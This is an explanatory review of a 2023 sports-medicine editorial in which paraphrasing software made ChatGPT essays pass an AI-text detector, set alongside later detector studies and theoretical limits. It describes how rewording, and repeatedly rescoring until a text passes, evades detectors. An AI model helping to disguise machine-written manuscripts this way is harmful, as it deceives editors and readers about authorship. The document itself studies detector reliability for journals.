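# Anderson et al. (2023): a sports-medicine test of paraphrasing against an AI-text detector

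## What did Anderson and colleagues test, and what did they find?

An AI-text detector is software that estimates, from the wording alone, whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Anderson, Belavy and colleagues (2023) tried to fool one in *AI did not write this manuscript, or did it?*, an editorial published in *BMJ Open Sport & Exercise Medicine* in February 2023. They asked ChatGPT for two essays, put both through a paraphrasing tool (software that rewords a text while trying to keep its meaning) and compared the detector's scores before and after. After paraphrasing, the first essay's score changed from almost certainly machine-written to almost certainly human, and the second's rose from somewhat likely human to nearly 100% human.

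ChatGPT was then less than three months old. OpenAI had launched it on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview (OpenAI, 2022), and within two months it had more than 100 million subscribers, according to *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues, 2023). *Perceptions and detection of AI use in manuscript preparation for academic journals*, a later study of abstracts from a management journal, treats papers from before the launch as plausibly free of language-model text.

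Journals worried more about researchers who would use ChatGPT without saying so than about those who openly named it as a co-author. Chemistry World reported that the *Science* family of journals banned text written by ChatGPT outright in January 2023, fearing that fabricated papers would enter the literature. Writing for the World Association of Medical Editors, Zielinski, Winker and colleagues (2023) warned in *Chatbots, ChatGPT, and Scholarly Manuscripts* that peer review might miss such text, and asked that every editor get tools to detect it, regardless of the journal's budget. Some journals already ran submissions through plagiarism checkers such as Turnitin and iThenticate, so a program that flagged AI text looked like a natural addition.

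### How to measure a detector

A detector gives each text a score. The vendor or the user then picks a threshold, and the software flags every text that scores at or above it. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, give the usual measures in compact form. Write *s* for the score, with higher values meaning "more AI-like", and τ for the threshold:

- Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is Pr(*s* ≥ τ | AI wrote the text): the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags.
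- The false positive rate is Pr(*s* ≥ τ | a person wrote the text): the share of human-written texts that it flags wrongly.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

Suppose an editor runs a detector on 100 manuscripts written by people and 100 written by ChatGPT, and it flags 5 of the human manuscripts and 90 of the ChatGPT ones. Its sensitivity is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%. If the editor raises the threshold, the detector will wrongly flag fewer human manuscripts but miss more of the ChatGPT ones. A sensitivity figure therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. AUROC measures how well the detector ranks AI texts above human ones, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

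### The two essays and their scores

On 24 December 2022 the authors asked ChatGPT for a paper on "the pros and cons of using AI to write scientific manuscripts", with Harvard referencing. It took 47 seconds. On 24 January 2023 they asked for a short essay on the pros and cons of AI in sports medicine, again with Harvard referencing, and had it after 1 minute and 36 seconds. (They started their own editorial on the day of the first request and submitted the final proof 45 days later.)

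They then ran each essay through the GPT-2 Output Detector, which OpenAI had released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, a much older model than the one behind ChatGPT. The detector gives a percentage for how strongly it rates a text as "Real", meaning human-written, and the "Real" and "Fake" scores add up to 100%. The authors used paraphrasing software to rewrite both essays and scored the new versions with the same detector.

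| Text | "Real" before | "Real" after | "Fake" before | "Fake" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1: AI in scientific writing | 0.02% | 99.52% | 99.98% | 0.48% |
| Essay 2: AI in sports medicine | 61.96% | 99.98% | 38.04% | 0.02% |

A higher "Real" score means "more human". The definitions above use the opposite convention, so the "Fake" columns are the ones to compare with a threshold. The percentages are also not measured hit rates, so a "Real" score of 99.52% does not mean that people wrote 99.52% of the texts with that score. Essay 1 got that score even though no person wrote it.

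Essay 1 is the stronger evidence about paraphrasing, since its score crossed almost the whole scale. The detector had already rated Essay 2 61.96% "Real" before it was paraphrased. An editor who flagged texts at 50% "Fake" would have passed the original ChatGPT text, so at that threshold paraphrasing changed the verdict on one of the two essays.

The number of verdicts that paraphrasing reversed depends on the threshold, though, and the editorial never sets one. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2024), in *The great detectives*, used the same detector with a cutoff of 1.46% "Fake", a figure they took from earlier work by Gao and colleagues. That cutoff is strict enough to flag a text the detector rates 98% "Real". It would flag the original essay 2, at 38.04%, but neither paraphrased essay, at 0.48% and 0.02%. Paraphrasing would then reverse both verdicts, whereas it would reverse only one if the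 cutoff were high enough for the original essay 2 to pass.

Essay 2's high starting score for "Real" had precedents. In 2022, Gao and colleagues ran 50 ChatGPT-written scientific abstracts through the same detector, and 17 scored below 50% "Fake", as Weber-Wulff and colleagues report in their survey of earlier tests. The editorial shows how widely the scores of two such texts can differ. The two requests had nearly the same form and went to the same chatbot a month apart, yet the essays started at 0.02% and 61.96% "Real". Two texts are too few to show whether the topic, the length or chance made the difference.

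Both essays were general discussions of AI, with no patients, methods or results of their own, unlike most of the manuscripts a sports-medicine journal judges. Anderson and colleagues call them academic papers, and they questioned whether the essays contained any original thought or only summarised what others knew.

### The invented references

Anderson and colleagues found a much plainer sign of machine writing in the bibliographies. ChatGPT had supplied references for both essays as requested, but their authors and titles did not match any real publications. Anderson and colleagues wrote that their own journal, or any other BMJ journal, would have rejected the papers for this alone. They did not assume that every journal would notice, since the many published corrections to reference lists suggest that not all reviewers look closely.

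Others saw the same thing. Zielinski and colleagues cite a preprint on drug discovery whose authors had ChatGPT draft text and found that only 6% of its references were correct. OpenAI had warned at ChatGPT's launch that the chatbot "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

This matters a good deal for the editorial's argument. Rewording an essay does not make a non-existent article real, so an editor who looked up the references would presumably have caught the paraphrased versions too, even though the detector rated them more than 99% human.

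That safeguard has since weakened but not disappeared. *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 guide for educators, describes invented references as a fault of older ChatGPT versions that has become less common with live web search. *Generative artificial intelligence and large language models in sports medicine*, a July 2026 review, still ranks them as the most significant integrity risk in day-to-day practice. The review also cites a measured rise in AI-generated text in five leading sports-medicine journals, from 2.38% in early 2023 to 6.25% in late 2024. These figures depend on a method of distinguishing AI-generated text from human writing, so there is some doubt about their precision.

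### Limits of the design

The most serious gap is the lack of any human-written text for comparison. Without it, we can't calculate a false positive rate or an AUROC, or know how this detector scores ordinary sports-medicine prose. If researchers' own papers typically score 99% "Real", the paraphrased essays' scores matched those of human writing. If the detector wrongly flags many of those papers, it has a second fault that the test could not reveal. Anderson and colleagues could have used their own editorial for comparison, but they report no score for it.

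They also did not repeat either step. OpenAI listed as a limitation that ChatGPT is sensitive to small changes in a request and to repeated attempts at the same one, so a second run could have produced a different essay with a different starting score. Paraphrasing the same essay again could also have changed the result. Generating ten essays per request and rewording each several times would have taken an afternoon and shown whether the jump from 0.02% to 99.52% was typical or due to chance.

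Anderson and colleagues identify the paraphrasing tool in the editorial's main text only as "paraphrasing-AI software", so a reader of that text cannot tell how heavily the tool rewrites or try it on other texts. They also report no check on whether the rewritten essays kept their meaning and quality. This matters to a journal because a tool that raises the "Real" score by mangling the prose is of little use to a cheat, since a reviewer will object to the prose.

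Anderson and colleagues do not say how they dealt with the detector's length limit. The detector accepts at most 510 tokens at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word), so Liu and colleagues had to cut their articles into pieces and average the scores. If Anderson and colleagues' essays ran longer than that, the published scores may reflect only the openings.

The sample is also very small. Two successes out of two give an observed success rate of 100%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 100%. The lower end is the true success rate *p* at which paraphrasing would succeed twice in a row with a probability of 2.5%, so *p*² = 0.025 and *p* ≈ 0.158. This calculation is generous because it treats the essays as a random sample of ChatGPT's output, although the authors chose two neighbouring topics and phrased the requests almost alike. It also counts essay 2 as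 a success because its score rose. If only reversals at the 50% line count, only one essay could have been reversed, and one success out of one puts the lower end at 2.5%.

The four scores are what the detector returned for those texts, and the gap on essay 1 is far too wide for rounding or a borderline threshold to explain. The test's limits concern how often the same thing would happen with other essays, paraphrasing tools and detectors. The editorial mentions two more detectors, GPTZero and AI Detector, but its authors say they tested neither.

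### What kind of publication it was

The journal commissioned the editorial and reviewed it internally. Six of the seven authors declared posts at the journal, including Evert Verhagen, its editor-in-chief. The journal accepted the editorial on 7 February 2023, the day the authors submitted their final proof, and published it nine days later. Deakin University's repository lists it as a "Letter or note", while Murdoch University's record labels it "Peer reviewed", which suggests more outside scrutiny than an internal review provides.

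Most of the text discusses plagiarism, the cost of AI tools and what journals might do about them, and the detector result takes up only a few sentences and one figure. Anderson and colleagues draw the modest conclusion that editors should not treat this one program as enough, because it "alone cannot seem to be relied on". Two essays are enough to support this, since one clear failure can show that a tool is not sufficient by itself, and essay 2 came close to being such a failure even before it was paraphrased. Roger Watson and Gregor Štiglic, two journal editors writing on the website of the Committee on Publication Ethics, similarly thought that editors could hardly rely on raw results from any such software and would still need human judgement.

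In 2025 the editorial was listed first on BMJ Open Sport & Exercise Medicine's *Top cited articles* page, and later work has sometimes cited it for broader claims than a test of two essays can support. Weber-Wulff and colleagues write that paraphrasing "significantly lowered" the detector's capabilities, although their table of earlier studies lists no evaluation metric for the test. Liu and colleagues cite it, together with the larger study by Weber-Wulff's group, for the statement that some detectors were ineffective on paraphrased text. That is accurate for the one detector and two essays tested in the editorial.

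## Why did paraphrasing change the score so much?

The detector scores a text by its wording, which a paraphrasing tool replaces. It also gives the score as a percentage on a scale that magnifies changes near 50% and shrinks them almost to nothing near 0% and 100%. Even a change from one end of the scale to the other can therefore be a poor measure of how much the text has changed.

### How the detector produces a percentage

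Anderson and colleagues said that how the score is calculated was outside the scope of their editorial, and pointed readers to an article on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts a text. The GPT-2 Output Detector, however, is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into groups. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI made it. OpenAI took RoBERTa, a language model that analyses text but does not generate it, and trained it further to tell GPT-2's output from WebText, the collection of web pages used to train GPT-2. The GPT-2 samples came from the largest version, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

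The detector splits an essay into tokens and keeps the first 510. RoBERTa turns these into two numbers, one for "Fake" and one for "Real", and a last step converts the pair into percentages. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that 100 tokens make about 70 English words, so the detector uses roughly the first 360 words. In an essay twice that long, the second half has no effect on the score unless the user enters it separately. This is worth doing because Solaiman and colleagues got slightly better accuracy by scoring several sections of a text than by entering it all at once.

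A high "Real" score means only that a text looks more like WebText than like GPT-2's output. A ChatGPT essay reworded with other software belongs to neither group, but the detector has no third label for it.

The detector did well on the kind of text it was trained on. Solaiman and colleagues tested it on 5,000 samples from WebText and 5,000 from GPT-2, none of them used in training, and it classified about 95% correctly. When OpenAI released the detector in November 2019, it nevertheless judged this "not high enough accuracy for standalone detection" and wanted users to add human judgement and metadata, such as how long a writer took to produce a text. Three months earlier, OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. That allows at most one error in 1,000 texts, while the detector made about one in 20.

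OpenAI also found that larger models' text was harder to recognise and expected the trend to continue. ChatGPT's underlying model, GPT-3, has 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2. It is therefore not very surprising that a detector trained on GPT-2 text scored ChatGPT's essay 2 as 61.96% "Real" before paraphrasing.

The team at Hugging Face, which hosts OpenAI's detector, warns on the model card that the detector's results on ChatGPT text might be inaccurate, and strongly advises against using it as a ChatGPT detector to make "grave allegations of academic misconduct". The team must have written this warning after ChatGPT launched, at least three years after OpenAI built the detector.

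### The scores in log-odds

Write *z* for the "Real" number minus the "Fake" number. In principle *z* can take any value, and the last step squeezes it into the range from 0% to 100%:

"Real" = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Solving the formula for *z* gives *z* = ln("Real" / "Fake"), the log-odds of "Real". When *z* is 0, the "Real" score is 50%. Increasing *z* from −2 to +2 raises the score from 12% to 88%, a gain of 76 percentage points. The same four-unit increase from +4 to +8 raises it from 98.2% to 99.97%, a gain of less than two points.

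Paraphrasing moved essay 1 from about −8.5 to +5.3 in log-odds, a shift of 13.9 units, and essay 2 from about +0.5 to +8.5, a shift of 8.0. Essay 1 therefore moved 1.7 times as far as essay 2 in log-odds, although it appears to have moved 2.6 times as far in percentage points (99.5 points against 38). Essay 1 also started so low that a shift of only 8.0 units would have left it at 38% "Real", and an editor using a 50% threshold would still have flagged it.

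Log-odds are also limited here because the detector's scores run only from 0.02% to 99.98%, or about −8.5 to +8.5 in log-odds, and two of the four essay scores are exactly at those limits. Quite different texts may get the same score there. Neither scale measures the amount of rewriting. Changing a handful of words could in principle shift *z* a long way, and a thorough rewrite could leave it unchanged.

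Neither the formula nor the training guarantees that the scores are calibrated, which would mean that people wrote about 90% of the texts with a "Real" score of 90%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) showed on several image and language tasks that modern networks' confidence doesn't match how often they are right. For the GPT-2 Output Detector, *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces false positive rates from RAID, a large benchmark for detectors. The detector wrongly flagged 8.71% of human texts at a threshold of 25% "Fake" and 3.38% at a threshold of 95%. So its mistakes on human texts are often extreme, since nearly two in five of the texts wrongly flagged at the lower threshold scored above 95%.

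Detectors can be well calibrated. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports a RoBERTa detector whose average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points, depending on the kind of text. But a detector can rank texts almost perfectly and still have a badly placed threshold. The detector that Ozaman (2026) trained on Kazakh text in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* reached an AUROC of 0.998 but flagged 7.6% of new human passages at the default threshold of 50%.

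### The same detector on 100 abstracts

Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts with detectors*, supply the human-written comparison that the editorial lacked, using the same detector and a ChatGPT version from the same winter. They collected 50 recent abstracts from *Nature Medicine*, *JAMA*, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet*. For each one, they gave ChatGPT the title and journal name and asked for an abstract in that journal's style. They kept the first answer and did not paraphrase it.

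The real abstracts had a median "Fake" score of 0.02%, and the middle half scored between 0.02% and 0.09%. The ChatGPT abstracts had a median of 99.98%, and the middle half scored between 12.73% and 99.98%. At least half of each group therefore scored at opposite ends of the scale, as expected from the squeezing step. The AUROC was 0.94.

Gao and colleagues then found that a threshold of 1.46% "Fake" best separated the two groups. At that threshold, the detector caught 43 of the 50 generated abstracts (86% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 50 real ones (94% specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate). With samples this small, the exact 95% confidence intervals run from about 73% to 94% for sensitivity and from 83% to 99% for specificity. Both estimates are probably a little high, because Gao and colleagues chose the threshold using the same abstracts on which they measured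 its performance.

Such a low cutoff is evidence against reading the score as a probability. Weber-Wulff and colleagues counted 17 generated abstracts that scored below 50% "Fake", so the detector caught 33 at that threshold and 10 more at 1.46%. At most 3 real abstracts can have scored between the two thresholds, so machine text made up at least 77% of the abstracts in that range (10 of at most 13). If the scores had been calibrated for this even mix of real and generated texts, machine text should have made up less than half of that range, because every abstract in it scored under 50%.

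The two thresholds give these verdicts on the editorial's essays:

| Text | "Fake" score | Log-odds of "Real" | Flagged at 50%? | Flagged at 1.46%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1, original | 99.98% | −8.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Essay 1, paraphrased | 0.48% | +5.3 | No | No |
| Essay 2, original | 38.04% | +0.5 | No | Yes |
| Essay 2, paraphrased | 0.02% | +8.5 | No | No |

The editorial's main finding still holds at the better cutoff of 1.46%. But Gao and colleagues fitted that cutoff to abstracts from leading medical journals, and the best cutoff for short essays about AI may be different.

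The paraphrased essays scored within the range of Gao and colleagues' real abstracts. Essay 2 ended at 0.02% "Fake", exactly the median for real abstracts. Essay 1 ended at 0.48%, higher than about three-quarters of them. An editor could have caught Essay 1 with a cutoff of, say, 0.4%, but by Gao and colleagues' figures that would also have wrongly flagged between 6% and roughly 25% of genuine abstracts.

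Gao and colleagues also compared the detector with human readers. Four members of the study team each judged 25 abstracts, knowing that some came from ChatGPT but not which ones.

| Reviewer's guess | Real abstracts | ChatGPT abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 43 | 16 |
| Generated | 7 | 34 |

The reviewers recognised 68% of the generated abstracts and wrongly suspected 14% of the real ones, which makes 77 correct verdicts out of 100, against 90 for the detector at its best threshold. The reviewers found the task surprisingly hard, even though they knew that some abstracts were generated, which a journal's reviewer normally does not know.

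The reviewers and the detector seem to have relied on different signs. The generated abstracts that the reviewers caught had much the same detector scores as those they missed (*p* = 0.45). The reviewers described the abstracts they suspected as vague and superficial. A paraphrasing tool that only swaps words and rearranges sentences would leave an essay just as vague, so a reader who notices vagueness might still object to it, though Gao and colleagues did not test this.

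### Why new wording matters

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. The program may draw from all the tokens according to their probabilities, or only from the 40 most likely. The method of picking leaves statistical traces in the text. *GLTR* (2019) introduced a tool that makes these traces visible, and found that human writing uses a wider range of a model's possible next words than generated text does.

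Fairly crude methods can detect such traces. Before the RoBERTa version, Clark, Radford and Wu built a detector at OpenAI that used only the frequencies of single words and adjacent word pairs. These frequencies carry no information about the argument and little about the grammar, yet the detector classified between 74% and 97% of texts correctly, depending on the size of the GPT-2 model and the rule for picking words. They noticed that text written under the restricted rule had too few proper nouns and too many pronouns. A method based on the total probability of a text did worse than simple word counts, although it is closer to the perplexity idea in the editorial's reference.

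The signal lies in word choice, so changing how the words are picked can remove it. Solaiman and colleagues trained a RoBERTa detector on text that the largest GPT-2 had written under the 40-word restriction. The detector was about 99% accurate on more text of that kind, but its accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance, on text that the same GPT-2 wrote without the restriction.

OpenAI knew of this weakness and tried to fix it. According to the instructions for the *GPT-2 Output Detector*, the company trained the released version on text generated with two different rules for picking words, so that it would also work on text generated with other rules. But all the generated text in that training mixture came from GPT-2. Other programs have different patterns of word choice, and a paraphrasing tool adds its own to ChatGPT's.

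The most likely explanation for the editorial's result is that rewording removed ChatGPT's typical word choices. The detector is known to depend on wording and can fail when word choice changes, and both essays scored as far more human after a second program reworded them. The explanation is still an inference, because Anderson and colleagues did not examine which features of the essays had changed.

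Changes in length could also have contributed, since making an essay longer or shorter would have put different sentences within the first 510 tokens. Clumsy synonyms or small errors might have raised the "Real" score too, since the web pages in WebText presumably contain plenty of both.

Someone could still find out by putting the original sentences back one at a time and scoring each version, which would show whether the change came from a few phrases or from the whole text. The editorial's supplementary files include both essays before and after paraphrasing, and OpenAI has published the detector. As OpenAI acknowledged when it released the detector, public access also helps people cheat, because anyone can score a reworded manuscript and keep rewording it until it passes.

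## Do larger and newer tests find the same?

Later tests confirm that paraphrasing can lower a detector's scores, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the detector. In a 2024 test on medical articles, one detector still caught every paraphrased text, while another caught fewer than a third. By late 2026, researchers had also found cases where paraphrasing made AI text easier to recognise.

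### Tests on medical writing

A month after the editorial, Elali and Rachid (2023) reported a similar result with the same detector in *AI-generated research paper fabrication and plagiarism in the scientific community*. They had ChatGPT invent a study comparing two arthritis drugs and put its three-sentence conclusion through an online rewording tool. The GPT-2 Output Detector's "Real" score rose from 1.99% to 78.55%. Results from two other detectors, Writer and GPTZero, also changed from machine-like to human-like.

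The passage's score changed by 5.2 units in log-odds, less than either of the editorial's essays (13.9 and 8.0). Its "Fake" score after rewording was 21.45%, so an editor using the 1.46% cutoff would still have flagged it. The rewording also left the last sentence without a proper subject, which a careful reviewer might notice.

Elali and Rachid then scored a paragraph of their own article, and the detector rated it 37.38% "Fake", higher than the reworded ChatGPT text. They say a person wrote the entire paragraph, though they also mention running the whole article through an AI tool to find grammatical errors.

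A test of one short passage adds little to Anderson et al.'s two essays, but Liu and colleagues ran a much larger test that also included human-written articles. They took 50 articles on rehabilitation from *Nature*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*, and had ChatGPT write a new introduction, discussion and conclusion for each one, based on the original title, methods and results. They then paraphrased the new sections with Wordtune, a commercial tool. In August 2023 they ran the 50 original articles, 50 ChatGPT versions and 50 paraphrased versions through six detectors, leaving out the methods and results sections, which were genuine in all three versions.

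Originality.ai caught all 50 ChatGPT versions and all 50 paraphrased ones. ZeroGPT caught 96% of the ChatGPT versions and 88% of the paraphrased ones, while Turnitin's rate fell from 94% to 30%. The effect of paraphrasing depended on the detector, so testing only Turnitin or only Originality.ai would have given a misleading picture of detectors in general.

The GPT-2 Output Detector caught 96% of the ChatGPT versions at the 1.46% cutoff. Across the 50 articles, its average AI score fell after paraphrasing, the same direction as the editorial's result. However, because scores were averaged over an article's parts, this strict cutoff would flag an article of up to 68 parts if just one scored nearly 100% "Fake".

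The detectors also differed in how often they flagged the original articles:

- Content at Scale wrongly flagged 28% of them and GPTZero 22%. These two were also the weakest on unparaphrased ChatGPT text, catching 52% and 70%.
- ZeroGPT wrongly flagged 8% at a cutoff of 42.45%, which caught 98% of all the AI articles. As in Gao and colleagues' test, choosing the cutoff on the same articles probably flatters both figures a little.
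- Turnitin flagged none. With only 50 articles, the exact 95% confidence interval still allows a true false positive rate of up to about 7%.

Liu and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.312 for GPTZero's perplexity scores and describe this as worse than chance. They most likely read the scale backwards, because a lower perplexity means that a text is more predictable and therefore more AI-like, and the AI articles did have lower perplexities than the originals. With the scale reversed, the AUROC is 0.688, which is weak but better than chance.

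### Human reviewers on the same articles

Four reviewers with a background in physiotherapy, two students and two professors, read the originals and the paraphrased versions. Liu and colleagues put the two versions of each article in different folders and had the reviewers wait at least a week between folders, to stop them from comparing the versions directly. The reviewers took a median of 5 minutes and 45 seconds per article.

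| Reviewer | Paraphrased articles recognised (of 50) | Originals wrongly suspected (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 31 | 10 |
| Student 2 | 45 | 14 |
| Professor 1 | 50 | 6 |
| Professor 2 | 48 | 6 |

The professors recognised 98% of the paraphrased articles between them, far more than Turnitin did, but wrongly suspected 12% of the originals. The reviewers' most common reasons for suspecting an article were incoherent content (34% of the reasons given), grammatical errors (20%) and claims without enough evidence (16%). Paraphrasing can add errors, so it may make a reader more suspicious even if it hides the text from a detector.

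The professors probably had an easier task than a journal would. Like Gao and colleagues' reviewers, they knew that some texts were fabricated. The originals came from four leading journals, whose papers are likely to be better written than a typical submission. The fabricated articles also combined ChatGPT's introductions and discussions with real methods and results, which may have made them less coherent than a manuscript written entirely by a chatbot.

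Other groups of reviewers have done much worse. *Confidence without consensus?*, a study of urology abstracts, cites results ranging from intermediate accuracy in gynaecology to roughly chance among experienced editorial board members. In an orthopaedic study, both the reviewers and commercial detectors failed almost completely. The two professors' results therefore don't show that experienced reviewers will generally catch paraphrased text.

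### Computer scientists' tests in 2023

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built their own paraphrasing tool, DIPPER. They trained it on 6.3 million pairs of passages from novels with more than one English translation, since two translators express the same content in different words. They set each detector's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of human texts and kept the same threshold after paraphrasing, so any fall in the detection rate had to come from the rewording.

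The best-known result concerns DetectGPT, which tests whether small changes to a text lower the probability a language model assigns to it. Before paraphrasing, it caught 70.3% of texts written by GPT-2, but after the heaviest rewording it caught only 4.6%. It caught none of the comparable texts from GPT-3.5, a much larger model closer to ChatGPT, even before paraphrasing. OpenAI's 2023 text classifier, a different program from the GPT-2 Output Detector, caught 30.0% of the GPT-3.5 texts before paraphrasing and 15.6% after. On answers to questions, its rate barely changed (40.5% before and 38.1% after). OpenAI withdrew this classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. Much of the detectors' weakness in these tests had nothing to do with paraphrasing, since they missed most text from the newer model even before it was paraphrased.

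Krishna and colleagues proposed that AI companies keep a copy of everything their models write. Anyone with a suspect text could then ask the company to search for a passage with similar content. Rewording changes a text's style but keeps most of its content, so the search should still find a match. In a database of 15 million passages, the search found 97.3% of the paraphrases of book-like text and 80.4% of the paraphrases of Wikipedia-like text, again at a false positive rate of 1%. With one million passages, it had found 90.0% of the Wikipedia-like paraphrases, so the method loses some accuracy as the database grows.

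A journal can't run such a search itself, because only the AI company has the records. The search also can't cover models that people run on their own computers, and it works poorly on passages shorter than about 50 tokens. Storing every user's conversations is a privacy risk.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, tested the same defence. The defence caught nearly all AI texts after one round of paraphrasing but fewer than about 60% after five. They also pointed out that it could incriminate an innocent writer. If a student wrote an essay alone and someone else asked the chatbot to reword it, the company's records would contain a close match for the student's essay.

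Sadasivan and colleagues' results for OpenAI's RoBERTa detector are the most useful comparison with the editorial, because the GPT-2 Output Detector is a RoBERTa detector from the same release. On text from a GPT-2 model, the large version caught 100% before paraphrasing and about 92% afterwards, at a false positive rate of 1%. When they made ten paraphrases of each text and kept the one that scored as most human, the detector still caught 80%. They also report a fall to 60%.

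This kind of detector still worked fairly well after a simple paraphrase of the text it was built for, but in the editorial, paraphrasing reversed its result on a ChatGPT essay. This suggests that the detector's age, as well as the paraphrasing, contributed to the editorial's result. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different paraphrasing tools and different kinds of text. Sadasivan and colleagues also suspect that trained detectors looked stronger in their tests because the detectors' training data may have included the human texts used for comparison.

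### Is there a limit that no detector can beat?

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every detector, including ones that nobody has built yet. It depends on the total variation distance (TV), a measure of how far human and AI text differ. Suppose that human writers produce each possible text *x* with probability P_H(*x*) and an AI produces it with probability P_A(*x*). Then

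TV = ½ Σ |P_H(*x*) − P_A(*x*)|,

where the sum runs over all possible texts. TV is 0 if the two sources write every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

TV is also the largest possible gap between a detector's true positive rate (TPR) and its false positive rate (FPR). At any threshold, therefore, TPR can be at most FPR + TV, and of course never more than 1. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR. Adding up the area under this ceiling gives

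AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

If TV is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts could then catch at most 21% of AI texts. To catch 90% while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts, TV would have to be at least 0.89.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains that overlap between human and AI writing limits how accurate a detector can be. If a person and a chatbot could both have written a text, its words alone can't prove which of them did. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, even the best possible detector is wrong in ½(1 − TV) of cases, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of texts. When TV is 0.2, the error rate is 40%.

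The theorem doesn't determine how large TV is for real writing, and nobody can measure it exactly. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that it shrinks as models improve, and their estimates did fall from smaller to larger versions of GPT-2. But detector results can give a lower bound. The GPT-2 Output Detector reached an AUROC of 0.94 on Gao and colleagues' medical abstracts, which, ignoring sampling error, requires a TV of at least 0.65. So ChatGPT's unedited abstracts were still quite different from human ones in early 2023.

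Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit is too pessimistic for someone who can examine more than one text. Suppose a social media account has posted hundreds of messages, either all written by a person or all written by a machine. Each message gives only weak evidence, but the evidence adds up. For *n* independent texts from the same source, TV between the two possible collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows, unless human and AI text are identical. The number of texts needed for a given AUROC grows at least in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the distance between single human and AI texts, so halving that distance requires about four times as many texts.

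Both results are correct, but they concern different questions. The limit applies to whatever text the detector receives, and a larger collection of text has a larger total variation distance (TV). Schnell adds that a longer text never makes the best possible detector worse, but that the error approaches zero only under further assumptions about how human and AI writing differ. This matters for a journal because it usually has a single manuscript, whose sentences are not independent samples and may come from both a person and a chatbot.

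Neither result can be used to predict what paraphrasing will do. Rewording AI text can bring it closer to human writing and lower TV, but it can also leave patterns that neither people nor the original chatbot produce, which would raise TV. This argument doesn't apply to the search of stored outputs, because that method relies on a record of what the model wrote as well as on the wording of the suspect text.

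### What newer tests found

Trained detectors are usually weakest on unfamiliar text. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained five detectors of the same general kind as the GPT-2 Output Detector. All five reached an AUROC of at least 0.994 on text like their training data but did worse on a different kind of text. None of the detectors in the study worked reliably across both new subjects and new AI models.

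In October 2026, Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors on texts that DIPPER, the 2023 research tool, had paraphrased once. AUROC rose for five of the nine. Yet all nine caught fewer AI texts at a threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary human texts. Five of them show the pattern:

| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
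| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 74% | 68% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL version) | 0.763 | 0.907 | 58% | 53% |
| RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT text | 0.724 | 0.814 | 23% | 19% |
| RADAR | 0.874 | 0.857 | 24% | 21% |
| Lastde | 0.840 | 0.814 | 41% | 18% |

AUROC and the detection rate can move in opposite directions because AUROC counts every comparison between an AI text and a human text, while the detection rate counts only AI texts above one high threshold. For example, Binoculars scores a text by comparing how predictable it is to two related language models. Before paraphrasing, 74% of the AI texts scored above the threshold and so outscored nearly every human text. We can work out from the AUROC that the other 26% outscored only about 45% of human texts on average. After paraphrasing, the share above the threshold fell to 68%, but the remaining 32% outscored about 80% of human texts. Paraphrasing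 had moved some of the highest-scoring AI texts below the threshold while making the lowest-scoring ones look much more machine-like.

Shill and Nandi conclude that the paraphrasing tool leaves its own detectable pattern in text. They checked this by paraphrasing the human texts too. At the same threshold, Binoculars wrongly flagged 14% of these, up from 1% before paraphrasing, and one version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%. When both the human and AI texts were paraphrased, all nine detectors had a lower AUROC than on the original texts. So part of the apparent improvement came from recognising paraphrased text, regardless of who wrote the original.

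The detection rate at a fixed threshold matters more to an editor, and by that measure paraphrasing still helped AI text pass. The effect was often small, though, and much smaller than the editorial's drop from 99.98% to 0.48% "Fake". Shill and Nandi limit their conclusion to ordinary paraphrasing, and cite other studies in which tools built to avoid detection still worked. Their own texts date from 2024, and some come from older models. For eight of the nine detectors, the model that generated the text also mattered more than any alteration. Binoculars, for example, separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly but did worse than chance on text from one older model.

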